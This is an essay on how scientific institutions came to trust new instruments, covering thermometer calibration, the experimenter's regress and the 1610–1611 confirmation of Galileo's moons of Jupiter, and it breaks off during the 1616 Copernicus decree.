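# How scientific institutions received new observational instruments, and what this shows about AI tools

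## What it means to accept an instrument's results

An observational instrument is a device that shows or records what the unaided senses cannot detect. Telescopes and microscopes are the oldest examples; X-ray plates and gravitational-wave detectors came later. Hackmann (1987), in *Scientific Instruments, “passive” and “active” explorers of nature*, uses the term for devices that reveal nature without rearranging it, and contrasts them with the air pump, whose user makes an artificial space and experiments inside it. Since 1610, when Galileo published what he had seen through a telescope, learned societies, universities, churches and journals have repeatedly had to decide whether to accept what such devices show. Research institutions and standards bodies (organisations whose members agree on technical rules for others to follow) now face a similar decision about AI tools, and critics often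 charge that their caution repeats the treatment of Galileo. Testing that charge requires knowing how long acceptance took in the earlier cases, who delayed it, and whether they had good reasons.

If an instrument shows something that nobody can detect without it, nobody can check the result by looking at the object directly. The result may show a real feature of the object, or it may be an artefact, which is a feature of the output that the instrument or its user produces and the object does not have. Galison's *Scientific forms of sight* describes a simple example. Funke, who drew microscope images in the mid-nineteenth century, saw a yellow edge around the field of view. He knew that a bad lens caused it, but he drew it anyway to be faithful to what he saw. Artefacts become a problem when nobody yet knows which features come from the instrument.

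Norton's *Experience generalized* points out that the senses, like instruments, are imperfect, and argues that the authority of experience always came from an unbroken physical connection between the object and the observer. An instrument can supply such a connection as well as an eye can, but somebody has to show that it does.

### Four ways of building trust

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out Allan Franklin's seven strategies for deciding whether to trust an instrument's results, which add to two that Ian Hacking had already described. Four ways of building trust matter most for the history of new instruments, and a kitchen thermometer can illustrate all of them. A cook can tell hot from cold by touch, but needs the thermometer to tell 71 degrees from 74 in the middle of a roast. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*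 (2026), following the philosopher Hasok Chang, explains that before scientists could measure temperature, they had to find phenomena stable enough to serve as standards.

Calibrating an instrument means checking it on things whose true values people already know. A cook can put a thermometer in melting ice, where it should show 0°C, and in boiling water, where it should show 100°C. Early thermometers were not calibrated this way. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on Chang's 2004 book of the same name, quotes Edmond Halley's 1693 complaint that each workman kept his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another".

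Calibrating an instrument requires a reliable reference point, and boiling water turned out to be a poor one. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s that marked two boiling points, about 204°F where water "begins to boyle" and 212°F where it "boyles vehemently". In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to resolve the problem. One of its members, Jean-André De Luc, had spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air, after which the water reached 112.2°C before it boiled off explosively. Chang repeated the old experiments and found that changing only the vessel, between metal, glass and ceramic, could shift the boiling temperature by three degrees. The committee recommended holding the thermometer in the steam, which gave steadier readings.

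Microscopists can check what they see against an object whose structure they already know. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, Hacking describes metal grids that begin as large pen-and-ink drawings with a letter in each square. The maker shrinks the drawing photographically and deposits metal on the result. Anyone who sees the same letters through a microscope knows they are really there, because people put them there.

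Even a perfect known object tests an instrument only in the cases it covers. Three thermometers, filled with mercury, alcohol and water, can all read correctly at 0 and 100 degrees and still disagree in between. In Chang's figures, which NYU's notes reproduce, the alcohol thermometer reads 22 and the water thermometer reads 5 when the mercury thermometer reads 25. Calibration at the two endpoints can't show which one is right in between.

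**Independent copies.** The next check is to compare the thermometer with a second one of the same type. The French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made this comparison a strict test in the 1840s. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must at least agree. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures, because the glass expands as well as the mercury and different glasses expand differently. Where an air thermometer showed 350°C, one mercury thermometer showed 360.5°C and another 354°C. Air thermometers passed. Two that Regnault filled with air at different densities agreed to within 0.3°C up to about 340°C. The test is useful because it needs almost no theory of heat, only the assumption that a thing cannot have two temperatures at once.

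Copies can share a fault, though. A shelf of identical water thermometers might agree very well and still mislead every cook who bought one.

A more demanding version is independent replication, which means obtaining the same result with other people and another instrument, without the discoverer's help. Excluding the discoverer keeps their mistakes and hopes from affecting the result, but it also makes a failed replication harder to interpret. The sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of laser. According to Feiten's summary in *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, he concluded that people learn such skill best, or only, from those who already have it. So if someone works alone from a published description and sees nothing, the reason may be their own lack of skill.

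One way to check an instrument is to compare it with another that works on a different principle. A cook can compare a glass thermometer, which depends on the expansion of a liquid, with a digital probe, which depends on a change in electrical resistance. A flaw in the glass is unlikely to occur in the electronics too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses an example from Franklin and colleagues in which such a comparison is essential. A physicist wants to test whether objects expand when they get hotter, but measures the temperature with a mercury thermometer, which works only if mercury expands when heated. To avoid assuming the result, the physicist can check the mercury thermometer against a constant-volume gas thermometer, in which the gas changes pressure without expanding.

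Hacking's own example comes from a laboratory where he learned to use microscopes. Electron microscopes showed small dots, called "dense bodies", in blood platelets. His mentor, Richard Skaer, thought the dots were artefacts and set out to prove it by photographing the same platelets with a fluorescence microscope, which works on unrelated physics. A lettered grid let him find the same spot in both sets of pictures. The dots lay in the same places, and within five minutes Skaer knew he had been wrong. Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for two such different processes to repeatedly produce the same false pattern.

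Agreement between instruments can even be the main reason to accept their results when there is little other evidence for any of them. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how far small pieces of clay shrank in them. According to NYU's notes, Chang concludes that the methods Wedgwood's critics preferred were each as poorly established as his own, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. Such agreement does support a result, but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on measurement, several inaccurate measurements may agree because they share a bias. The strength of the support depends on how different the instruments are, and judging that takes some theory.

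**A theory of how it works.** The column in a thermometer rises because liquids expand with heat. Someone who knew the exact law of expansion could calculate the temperature from the column's height. More generally, someone who wants to know a quantity X (temperature) but can observe only a quantity Y (the height of the column) needs a law X = f(Y). Finding f by experiment requires pairs of values of X and Y, but the values of X are unknown. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement, "nomic" meaning "to do with laws".

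De Luc tried to find the most accurate thermometer liquid by mixing equal amounts of ice-cold and boiling water, which should end up exactly halfway between the two temperatures, at 40 on his 80-degree scale. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. But his calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat to warm by each degree, and John Dalton objected in 1808 that nobody had settled whether it does.

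Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1821 argument for the air thermometer relied much more on theory. He took heat to be a fluid called caloric. If c is the amount of free caloric in each molecule of a gas and ρ is the density of the gas, then on his assumptions the pressure is P = K₁ρ²c² and the temperature is T = K₂ρc², where K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first by the second gives P = KρT, with K = K₁/K₂. Density is inversely proportional to volume, so at constant pressure the volume of a gas is a true measure of its temperature. The air thermometer was a good instrument even though caloric does not exist.

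Hacking concludes from cases like this that people need theory to build a microscope but not to use one. When Ernst Abbe showed in 1873 that microscopes form images by diffraction, and not in the way everyone had supposed, biologists still believed what they had seen through them. This suggests that lacking a correct theory of an instrument is a fairly weak reason to reject it. Theory matters more when there is only one type of apparatus and no way to interfere with the object. In such cases, as with radio telescopes, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on experiment counts a well-supported theory of the apparatus as a reason to trust its results. Creţu (2022), in *Perspectival Instruments*, takes seriously the danger that this theory and the theory of the phenomenon may support only each other.

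All four ways involve some borrowing. Scientists discovered that water does not always boil at 100°C by using thermometers whose makers had assumed that it does. Chang thinks this circularity is not vicious, because people start from the standards they have, use them to make better instruments, and then use the instruments to correct the standards. He calls this process epistemic iteration. It works, but it can take a long time, more than a century in the case of the thermometer.

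### The experimenter's regress

Collins thinks these methods cannot settle some disputes. In the experimenter's regress, people judge a detector good because its results are correct, and judge the results correct because the detector is good. The builders of the lasers Collins studied never faced this problem, because they could tell that a laser worked when it made concrete smoke. Joseph Weber claimed from 1969 to have found gravitational waves with his detectors, but nobody knew whether a working detector should find any. Collins (2018), in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism*, traces the problem to skill. Nobody can fully write down the knowledge that experimenting depends on, so the only reliable sign that someone has done an experiment properly is the right result, which is what the two sides disagree about.

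Physicists can calibrate a detector by feeding it an artificial signal of known strength and checking whether it responds. Collins argues that this helps only if the artificial signal resembles the real one closely enough, and that a determined critic can deny that it does. When he asked physicists how they judged one another's experiments, they mentioned factors such as laboratory size, a colleague's reputation and even nationality. He inferred that no scientific criteria were available.

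The inference is weak because, as Feiten notes, scientists' use of other criteria does not show that scientific ones did not exist. Franklin replies that physicists reached a reasoned judgement without a formal rule, as often happens in sound judgement. Collins now claims less than he once did. He holds that data do not settle a dispute in the short term as long as somebody is willing to keep arguing, and that we cannot know whether nature determines the conclusion in the long term.

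The regress seems to be a matter of degree. It hardly arises for the kitchen thermometer, which can easily be checked against ice, a second thermometer or a digital probe. It is worst for an instrument that is the first of its kind, is built to detect something nobody has found, and cannot be tested on a known object. Honest and competent people may argue about such an instrument for years, and a long argument is not in itself evidence that anyone is being obstructive.

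### Three different delays

Statements such as "it took them fifty years to accept the microscope" run together delays that have different causes. It helps to separate three:

- The confirmation lag is the time from the publication of a result to its acceptance by the competent specialists.
- The adoption lag is the time from a working instrument to its routine use in a field.
- The doctrinal lag is the time until an institution accepts the theory that the results are used to support, counting from the publication of the results.

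The confirmation, adoption and doctrinal lags can differ widely, as an invented example shows. In 1800 a mining engineer builds a thermometer for deep shafts and publishes the finding that rock gets three degrees warmer with every hundred metres of depth. Two other groups build their own instruments and get the same figure, and by 1803 everyone who knows about mines and thermometers believes it, so the confirmation lag is three years. But the instrument is expensive and breaks easily, and mines do not use it routinely until 1840, an adoption lag of forty years. The engineer also argues from the readings that the Earth is molten everywhere below a thin crust. The state mining academy keeps teaching that it is solid until 1890, so the doctrinal lag is ninety years.

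The academy in the story might have accepted every thermometer reading in 1803 and still rejected the theory that the Earth is molten below its crust, because the readings do not prove the theory. A historian who wrote that the academy resisted the thermometer for ninety years could therefore be mistaken. Most of the Earth below the crust is solid rock, so the academy was right to reject the theory during those ninety years, before it changed its mind.

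### Resistance and neglect

A delay can also come from either resistance or neglect. People resist a result when they examine it and reject it, or refuse to examine it at all, whereas a neglected result is one nobody looks at. The usual example of neglect is Gregor Mendel's 1865 work on heredity, which went almost unnoticed for thirty-five years.

Most writing about resistance to scientific discovery has looked for it outside science. The sociologist Bernard Barber complained in the subtitle of a 1961 article that resistance by scientists themselves had not received the scrutiny given to religious and ideological sources (cited in Lederberg's 2004 letter, *resistance to scientific discovery*). In 1972, the molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed that a discovery is "premature" if no simple series of logical steps connects its implications to what scientists already accept. According to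 Hook, in *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a volume of responses to Stent, he thought it appropriate to ignore such claims because otherwise false leads would overwhelm everyone. Ignoring them takes little effort, but scientists will occasionally overlook work as important as Mendel's. This perhaps does not happen often, since Wolfgang Glänzel and Eugene Garfield found premature discovery to be rare in a citation analysis listed in Garfield's *Essays on Delayed Recognition*.

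Resistance and neglect call for different evidence. People who resist usually leave letters, verdicts and counter-experiments, from which we can work out their reasons. Neglect leaves very little evidence, and it is easy to mistake for hostility, especially if the discoverer tells the story.

The cases from 1610 to 2016 include every kind of outcome. Physicists accepted X-rays within weeks, while biologists took far longer to rely on the microscope. Physicists were right to reject Weber's results, but many French physicists were wrong to accept N-rays, a nonexistent radiation that they reported from 1903. A list of only vindicated pioneers would make every doubter look foolish by leaving out the cases in which doubters were right. Similarly, Collins and his colleagues in the sociology of science look for social influences on true beliefs as well as false ones. The cases are not a random sample,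 so they can't be used to estimate how often institutions get it right. Whether a delay was reasonable depends on which of the four checks people could have made at the time, and whether they made them.

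## The telescope in 1610 and 1611

On 13 March 1610 a printer in Venice finished *Sidereus Nuncius* ("Starry Messenger"), a short Latin book by Galileo Galilei, who taught mathematics at the University of Padua. Galileo described what he had seen through a telescope, an instrument that a Dutch spectacle-maker had first demonstrated in public about eighteen months earlier. He wrote that the Moon is mountainous like the Earth, and that there are far more stars than the naked eye can see, including eighty new ones around Orion's belt and sword. He also reported that four small bodies travel round Jupiter. He named them the Medicean Stars after the Medici, the rulers of Florence, because he wanted a post at their court.

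Jupiter's moons were the hardest part of Galileo's book to check. By the end of 1609, craftsmen in several Italian cities were selling weak telescopes that showed some of the Moon's unevenness but not Jupiter's moons. Biagioli, in *Replication or Monopoly?*, quotes Galileo's warning that without at least a good 20-power telescope "one will try in vain" to see everything in the book.

Jupiter's moons were hard to see in 1610 mostly because of glare. They never appear farther from Jupiter than about a third of the width of the full Moon, and the planet is much brighter than they are. The lenses of the time surrounded bright objects with blur and coloured fringes, which hid the moons at low power. At 20 power, the gap between planet and moon looks twenty times wider than to the naked eye. Modern binoculars show the moons at ten power or less, so the need for higher power had as much to do with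 poor lenses as with the moons' closeness to a bright planet.

Magnification alone wasn't enough to discover Jupiter's moons either. Van Helden, Dupré and colleagues (2010) point out in *The origins of the telescope* that Galileo already had a 20-power telescope in early December 1609, when Jupiter was the brightest object in the evening sky after the Moon, but recorded nothing about it. He discovered the moons in January, after finishing another telescope of the same power with better lenses.

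Galileo told his readers how to find out whether their own telescope was strong enough. They should draw two circles or two squares, one with 400 times the area of the other, and put them up on a wall. Then they should stand some way off and look at the small figure through the telescope with one eye, and at the large figure with the other eye unaided. If the two look equally big, the telescope is strong enough. The power of a telescope is the factor m by which it enlarges widths, and areas grow with the square of widths, so

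m = √(area of large figure ÷ area of small figure) = √400 = 20.

This was a simple way to calibrate a telescope. According to *„Nyní jsem hvězdným poslem já“* (Ledvoňová, 2016), the Jesuit mathematician Odo van Maelcote described a more careful version a year later, with three circles and fixed distances of 18 and 300 palms.

### Moons or flaws in the glass

The two figures calibrate only the magnification and can't show that a dot next to Jupiter is really there. Anyone who doubted what a telescope showed on the ground could go to the ship or tower and check, which was impossible with Jupiter. The instruments also performed worse on the sky than on the ground. They doubled some stars and gave others false discs, and these discs later became important in the dispute over Copernicus.

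A letter of 22 January 1611 in Galilei's *Le opere. Volume XI. Carteggio 1611-1613* (2001) shows how specific the doubts could be. Its writer, Christoph Grienberger, was a mathematician at the Collegio Romano, the Jesuit college in Rome. He had noticed more than once that a light between two panes of glass produces four reflections, apparently one from each surface. Because a telescope's two lenses also have four surfaces, he suspected that the four moons Galileo had reported were reflections of Jupiter. Later, through a stronger eyepiece, he saw two Marses, nearly equal in size and brightness, and almost believed both were real. But when he changed the telescope's position, the false Mars moved from the right of the real one to the left, and from above it to below, which showed that it was an artefact of the instrument.

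Galileo's case for the moons relied on the fact that the dots near Jupiter moved while the telescope stayed the same. On 7 January 1610 he saw three dots, two east of the planet and one west, and took them for fixed stars. The next night all three were to the west. The ninth was cloudy. On the tenth he saw only two, both to the east, and by the eleventh he had decided that they were not fixed stars. He found the fourth on the thirteenth, after mounting the telescope more firmly. It had probably been outside his field of view, which covered only a third to two thirds of the Moon's width.

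Galileo then kept watching until 2 March, even though he was already sure and feared that somebody else would publish first. The book contains more than sixty arrangements of Jupiter's moons on forty-four nearly consecutive nights, which take up about 40 per cent of the text. Luca Valerio, a mathematician in Rome, explained in May 1611 why this record was convincing. The same glass, aimed at the same planet in the same way, can't by itself produce three stars to the west on one evening and a quite different arrangement on another. Galileo made the point as a joke, offering 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that put moons around one planet and not around the others.

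The argument is good, but it requires many nights of observation. Someone who looked for a few minutes saw some dots and could not tell whether they were moons, fixed stars or reflections.

### The first confirmations

Galileo's first attempt to persuade other astronomers in person failed for roughly this reason. On 24 and 25 April 1610, on his way home from showing the moons to the grand duke of Tuscany, he stopped in Bologna, where the professor of mathematics, Giovanni Antonio Magini, had invited guests to look through the telescope. Magini was a rival who envied Galileo's sudden fame. A few weeks later he told Kepler that those present had been unable to see the moons perfectly, and in other letters he described the visit as a fiasco. Galileo left early on the 26th, probably because he had to teach in Padua.

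Magini's assistant, Martin Horky, wrote to Johannes Kepler, the emperor's mathematician in Prague, that the telescope worked wonderfully on the ground but failed in the sky, where it showed single stars as double. He was probably right about the double images. He then attacked Galileo in a pamphlet, the only critique printed that year. According to IMSS's *Martin Horky*, Magini responded by throwing him out of the house, and Kepler broke off their friendship.

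Horky's pamphlet accidentally confirmed Galileo's observations. Horky wrote that he had seen two tiny spots near Jupiter on the first night and four on the second, and Galileo's log records the same arrangements for those nights. Kepler, who had received a list of positions from Galileo, noticed the match. So Horky had seen the moons but did not believe they were real. His doubt was defensible after two nights with an instrument that made single stars look double, but it did not justify his charge that Galileo had invented the moons for money.

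Kepler had by then taken Galileo's side. In a long letter of 19 April, printed by early May, he endorsed the discoveries without having seen the moons, and admitted that he might look rash. The emperor's best usable telescopes magnified only ten times, and the one 20-power telescope available to Kepler was too dim and blurred. He was therefore judging the book credible without adding any observation of his own. His endorsement still mattered a great deal in Florence. The grand duke had seen the moons several times in April, but waited until July to formally offer Galileo a position. Biagioli thinks he wanted a foreign opinion, since other princes would laugh at the Medici if the stars named after them turned out to be flaws in a lens.

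Antonio Santini, a Venetian merchant with no particular training in astronomy or optics, was the first person to see Jupiter's moons without Galileo's help. He built his own telescope and had observed them by late May, about two months after Galileo's book appeared. Then Jupiter moved too close to the Sun in the sky for anyone to observe it, and Galileo's log has a gap from 21 May to 25 July.

When Jupiter became visible again, Kepler asked Galileo for a telescope. Galileo replied that his best one was now in the grand duke's gallery, and that he had taken apart his lens-grinding machine to move to Florence. Kepler observed the moons from 30 August to 9 September with a telescope that Galileo had sent to the Elector of Cologne, and published the results. This was not a fully independent replication, because Galileo had made the instrument. Santini saw the moons again in September with his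 own telescope. Thomas Harriot saw them in England in October, two months after he obtained a 20-power instrument, and Nicolas-Claude Fabri de Peiresc and Joseph Gaultier saw them in France in November. The English and French observations had little influence on the debate in Italy.

### The Collegio Romano

Christoph Clavius, the senior mathematician at the Collegio Romano, was the person whose opinion counted most in Catholic Europe. He was in his seventies, had written standard textbooks, and had helped reform the calendar under Pope Gregory XIII. His colleague Paolo Lembo had built a telescope that showed the unevenness of the Moon and many new stars, but not the moons of Jupiter. On 17 September 1610 Galileo wrote to Clavius that he wasn't surprised they hadn't seen the moons. He said that the telescope might not be good enough, and that it needed a firm support because even the observer's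 pulse and breathing would shake it too much.

On 1 October the painter Lodovico Cigoli reported to Galileo that Clavius was laughing at the four stars. Clavius had supposedly told a friend of Cigoli's that seeing them would take a telescope that first made them and then showed them. The historian James Lattis doubts that this happened and thinks that, if it did, the story was old by October. Ledvoňová finds some support for the story in a letter of 9 October from Santini, which also mentions mockery in Rome.

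Despite what Clavius had said, his group kept looking. By November they had two good telescopes, an improved one from Lembo and a gift from Santini. Grienberger wrote that Santini's magnified nearly 1,200 times. He was counting area, as in Galileo's test with the two figures, so the linear magnification was about √1,200, or 34. The Jesuits saw the dots near Jupiter with these telescopes on 22, 23, 26 and 27 November, but Clavius still wrote that they were not sure whether these were planets. From 28 November they recorded the positions every day they could. On 17 December Clavius sent Galileo diagrams and wrote that the four dots were clearly not fixed stars, since they moved relative to Jupiter.

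This letter convinced people whom Galileo had been unable to convince. Mark Welser, a well-connected scholar in Augsburg, had refused to believe in the moons because several leading mathematicians did not. On 7 January 1611 he asked Clavius whether the news was true, and by April he was telling a friend that Clavius had removed his last doubt. Grienberger wrote to Galileo to explain his own slowness, saying that claims so hard to believe "neither can nor should" be believed easily.

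Galileo arrived in Rome at the end of March 1611. On 19 April Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the Church's leading theologian and himself a Jesuit, sent the college's mathematicians five questions. He had looked through a telescope and seen what he called some very marvellous things about the Moon and Venus, but he was hearing conflicting opinions. He asked whether they could confirm that:

- there are many stars invisible to the naked eye, and the Milky Way and the nebulae are collections of small stars;
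- Saturn is three stars joined together;
- Venus waxes and wanes like the Moon;
- the Moon has a rough and uneven surface;
- four moving stars travel round Jupiter.

Clavius, Grienberger, Maelcote and Lembo answered on 24 April. They confirmed the phases of Venus and the moons of Jupiter without reservation. They thought it likely that the Milky Way consists of stars, although parts of it still looked continuous to them. Saturn looked oblong, and they couldn't make out the three separate bodies Galileo had reported. Their caution about Saturn was justified, because Galileo's two side stars were really its rings, which no telescope of the time could show properly.

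Clavius and his younger colleagues disagreed about the Moon. All of them saw the unevenness, but Clavius thought the surface might be smooth and the Moon's substance denser in some places than in others, so that it took up sunlight unevenly. His younger colleagues accepted mountains. Galileo's best evidence for mountains was that bright points appear in the dark part of the Moon, grow, and join the bright part after two or three hours, as peaks on Earth catch the sunrise before the valleys do. Differences in density could explain permanent spots more easily than these changing ones. A friend of Welser's had suggested that the mountains might lie inside a perfectly smooth transparent globe, like coloured stones in crystal. No telescope could refute this, but there was little reason to accept it. Coyne (2015), in *The Jesuits and Galileo*, attributes Clavius's doubt partly to loyalty to Aristotle's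 philosophy, which Catholic doctrine relied on, and partly to age. Clavius died in 1612, and he may not have wanted to leave statements he would not live to defend.

In May the college held a celebration for Galileo, with several cardinals present. Maelcote gave a lecture, the "Starry Messenger of the Roman College", in which he called himself the second starry messenger and confirmed the discoveries. He declined to say whether the Moon's appearance came from mountains or from density, or whether Venus has phases because it circles the Sun. The college's philosophers still thought he wasn't cautious enough. Grégoire de Saint-Vincent, another Jesuit who was there, recalled many years later that they had murmured during the lecture.

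On 24 May Claudio Acquaviva, the general of the Jesuits, sent the whole order a circular calling for "uniformity of doctrine", meaning the philosophy of Aristotle as Thomas Aquinas had adapted it. Coyne says this requirement had nothing directly to do with Copernicus, but thinks the letter reflected a growing worry about the astronomers' enthusiasm, which the timing makes plausible. Acquaviva did not withdraw the college's confirmation of anything it had seen. The later quarrel that led to the rulings of 1616 and 1633 was over whether the Earth moves, not the existence of Jupiter's moons.

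### Who refused to look

Pope Paul V received Galileo on 22 April 1611 and would not let him speak on his knees. Galileo wrote the same day that many cardinals had wished to see his observations and that all had come away satisfied. In the popular story, a pope refuses to look through Galileo's telescope. Library of Social Science (2016) identifies that pope as Urban VIII, but in April 1611 he was still Cardinal Maffeo Barberini and wrote to the Medici that he would gladly help Galileo wherever he could.

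Some people refused to look through the telescope, and those whose names survive were professors of philosophy. Wootton writes in *Galileo's telescopes* that Galileo offered a look to scholars in Venice, Padua, Florence, Pisa and Bologna, and that by the summer of 1610 he was becoming alarmed, because some had declined and others had looked and seen nothing. In August he complained to Kepler, without naming anyone, that the principal philosophers at Padua had the "stubbornness of an asp" and would not look at the planets, the Moon or the telescope, although he had offered a thousand times.

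The person best known for refusing to look through the telescope is Cesare Cremonini, who taught Aristotle's philosophy at Padua and was Galileo's friend. The evidence is a letter in which Paolo Gualdo, who knew both men, told Galileo about a conversation with Cremonini. In the translation in IMSS's *Cesare Cremonini*, Cremonini told Gualdo, "All this staring through those lenses just befuddles my brain." Biagioli takes this to mean that he would not look for fear of a headache. Library of Social Science also gives the opposite reading, that he had looked long enough to get one. In its version of the letter, however, Cremonini also says that he doesn't want to approve of things he has not seen. He may have tried a telescope briefly, but he seems to have declined to check the moons.

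Galileo is the only source for the claim that Giulio Libri, a philosopher at Pisa, did not want to look through the telescope. When Libri died in December 1610, Galileo remarked that Libri, who had never wanted to see the telescope's discoveries while on earth, might see them on his way to heaven.

Cremonini's refusal was less foolish than it sounds. A telescope was an optical device, and optics was a branch of mathematics, so Van Helden and colleagues think he considered it irrelevant to questions about what the heavens are. Biagioli adds that the university employed him to teach Aristotle, and that confirming Galileo's claims would have ruined his career. Still, he was refusing to examine evidence, and having the highest salary of any academic in Italy doesn't justify that. His refusal did very little to delay acceptance of Galileo's discoveries. Gualdo wrote about it in July 1611, seven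 months after Clavius had confirmed the moons, and no astronomer is known to have waited for Cremonini's opinion.

### Why it took nine months

Biagioli takes the Jesuits' letter of 17 December 1610 as a conservative date for the end of the debate, which makes the confirmation lag nine months, or 279 days. The lag would be six months if measured to Kepler's observations and about two if measured to Santini's, but Santini was not an authority and his result was not printed until 1611.

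Jupiter was too near the Sun to observe for 65 of the 279 days. The other days fell in three periods: the ten weeks before it disappeared, the seventeen weeks between its return and the Jesuits' first sight of the moons on 22 November, and the 25 days they then took to confirm what they had seen. A good explanation of the delay must mainly account for the seventeen weeks.

The people whose agreement settled the debate over Jupiter's moons had been looking for them since soon after Galileo's book came out. The historian Stillman Drake blamed obstinacy for the resistance to Galileo. He thought the arguments against Galileo were too silly for a modern reader to take seriously, although he granted that good astronomers had trouble finding a suitable telescope. Some opponents were obstinate, but most of them never gave in, so their obstinacy can't explain why the debate ended when it did. In February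 1611 Galileo wrote that his only remaining opponents were the followers of Aristotle, and that he had no hope of winning over those at Padua.

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science, argued that what people saw through a telescope was so ambiguous that Galileo needed propaganda and additional assumptions to make it convincing, and that the ambiguity went away only after people had learned to interpret what they saw in a new way. This is partly true of the Moon, where Clavius and his colleagues saw the same patches and disagreed about what they were. The historian Terrie Bloom has argued that Harriot, who drew the Moon through a telescope before Galileo did, recognised its roughness only after reading Galileo's book. Feyerabend's theory fits the evidence from Jupiter much less well. Horky saw the same dots as Galileo while trying to discredit him, and the Jesuits, who were not Copernicans,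 became convinced less than four weeks after getting good telescopes. A change in their whole way of seeing would presumably have taken longer.

Van Helden and colleagues emphasise how hard the instruments were to make and use. Ordinary spectacle lenses magnified about eight times at best. To get more, Galileo had to learn to grind his own, and only a handful of the 60 to 100 large lenses he made over some eight months were good enough. A beginner looking into the tube saw a small round window at the far end and had to learn to look through it, and the view shifted whenever the eye moved. These difficulties explain the bad nights at Bologna. They also fit the seventeen weeks well, since Lembo was building telescopes throughout and seeing everything except the moons. They fit Santini's case less well, because he was a merchant with no training and saw the moons by May, although he lived in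 Venice, where the best glass was.

Biagioli uses Santini to argue that replication was fairly easy, and that Galileo knew this and feared competition more than disbelief. *Sidereus Nuncius* has a bare diagram of the telescope, and leaves out the focal lengths, the type of glass and the ring that covered the poor outer part of the front lens. In March Galileo had ten telescopes that could show the moons, and he planned to give them to princes and cardinals, who could praise him but would not make discoveries of their own. He did not meet astronomers' requests for one. Kepler had written that he would like a telescope so that he could "anticipate" Galileo in finding moons of Saturn, which probably made Galileo less willing to send him one. Magini asked for an eyepiece in October and didn't get it. Galileo advised the Jesuits about supports, but told Clavius about the covered lens only after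 Clavius had confirmed the moons and asked about it.

Nobody at the time seems to have found Galileo's secrecy unethical. People treated him as an inventor with a trade secret, much as they later treated the microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek. Venice had rewarded him for the telescope in 1609 with tenure and a higher salary, and had ordered him not to teach others how to make it. Secrecy also helped him become the first to announce the odd shape of Saturn and the phases of Venus in 1610, though the Jesuits had noticed the changes in Venus on their own before they heard from him.

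Biagioli's argument creates a problem for his own view, because Galileo's refusal to share his telescopes could have caused a long delay only if good ones were hard to make. The Jesuits' experience suggests that they were hard enough to make for the refusal to matter. A good telescope from Galileo in August might have saved Clavius up to three months, and Kepler a few weeks. But Galileo may not have had one to spare. In May, when he asked the Medici for permission to send a telescope to Prague, he mentioned that he had no good ones ready. Even so, if anyone prolonged the seventeen weeks by choice, it was probably Galileo.

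The Jesuits, by contrast, did about as well as they could have. They had no instrument that worked on a different principle, and nobody could yet fully explain how a telescope forms its image. But they built their own telescopes, watched whether the dots moved as moons should, and ruled out reflections. In a 1974 article, Albert Van Helden called the time Galileo needed to convince all reasonable people "astonishingly short".

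Ledvoňová agrees that the Jesuits lacked a good telescope, but adds that the order's rules also held them back. Its teaching regulations specified which doctrines professors could defend in public, and members were expected to agree publicly. Clavius could not risk supporting such a book and being wrong. The rules explain little of the nine months, because Clavius wrote to Galileo only 25 days after his group first saw the moons, and they spent most of those days recording positions. The rules better explain what came later. The college took five more months to say publicly what Clavius had said in his letter, and when Maelcote did so, he left out what the discoveries might mean for Aristotle or Copernicus. Two years afterwards, as censorship within the order tightened, Grienberger told Galileo, "I do not have the same freedom as you."

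## The Church's rulings against Copernicus

Nicolaus Copernicus proposed in 1543 that the Earth turns on its axis once a day and circles the Sun once a year. Catholic authorities hardly objected for seventy years, according to *What does the Decree on Copernicanism Say?*, an article in INTERS, an online encyclopedia of religion and science. Their opposition grew after 1610, when Galileo used his discoveries to argue that the Earth moves. The Church ruled against the idea in 1616 and 1633, and kept some Copernican books on its list of banned works until 1835.

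The rulings did not concern the telescope, which appears nowhere in the theologians' opinion of 1616, the decree that followed or Galileo's sentence of 1633. Jesuit astronomers kept using telescopes throughout this period. In 1651 two Jesuits in Bologna, Giovanni Battista Riccioli and Francesco Maria Grimaldi, published maps of the Moon, and astronomers still use their system of names, including the Sea of Tranquility.

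### What the telescope proved

The most important evidence came from Venus. In Ptolemy's ancient system, everything circles the Earth. Venus also moves round a smaller circle, whose centre always lies on the line from the Earth to the Sun. Astronomers usually placed this smaller circle nearer to us than the Sun. Venus would then always have its sunlit side facing mostly away from us, and we would never see more than a crescent. Galileo saw Venus change from a full disc to a half disc to a crescent and back. Venus can look full only when it is on the far side of the Sun, and a crescent only on the near side, so it must circle the Sun.

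The phases of Venus ruled out Ptolemy's system, but they did not show that the Earth moves. In the Tychonic system, which the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed before the telescope existed, the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a fixed Earth. The Sun, the Earth and the planets have the same relative positions at every moment as in Copernicus's system, and the two systems differ only in which body stands still. Venus therefore has the same phases in both.

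Galileo's other discoveries removed objections to Copernicus. Jupiter's moons showed that a body can keep its moons while it moves, and the Moon's mountains made the Earth look less different from the heavens. In *The Galileo affair*, Finocchiaro calls the discoveries a crucial but not conclusive confirmation of Copernicus. "Crucial" seems too strong, since a follower of Tycho could accept all of them. Astronomers had to observe the stars to choose between Tycho's system and Copernicus's.

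### The decree of 1616

In December 1613 Galileo wrote to his former student Benedetto Castelli about biblical passages such as the one in which God stops the Sun for Joshua. He argued that scripture is not an authority on astronomy. He knew the subject was delicate. The catalogue entry for the Royal Society's *Letter from G[alileo] G[alilei] to Padre Benedetto Castelli* records that in the manuscript the word "false", in a passage about scripture, is crossed out and replaced with a phrase meaning "differing from the truth".

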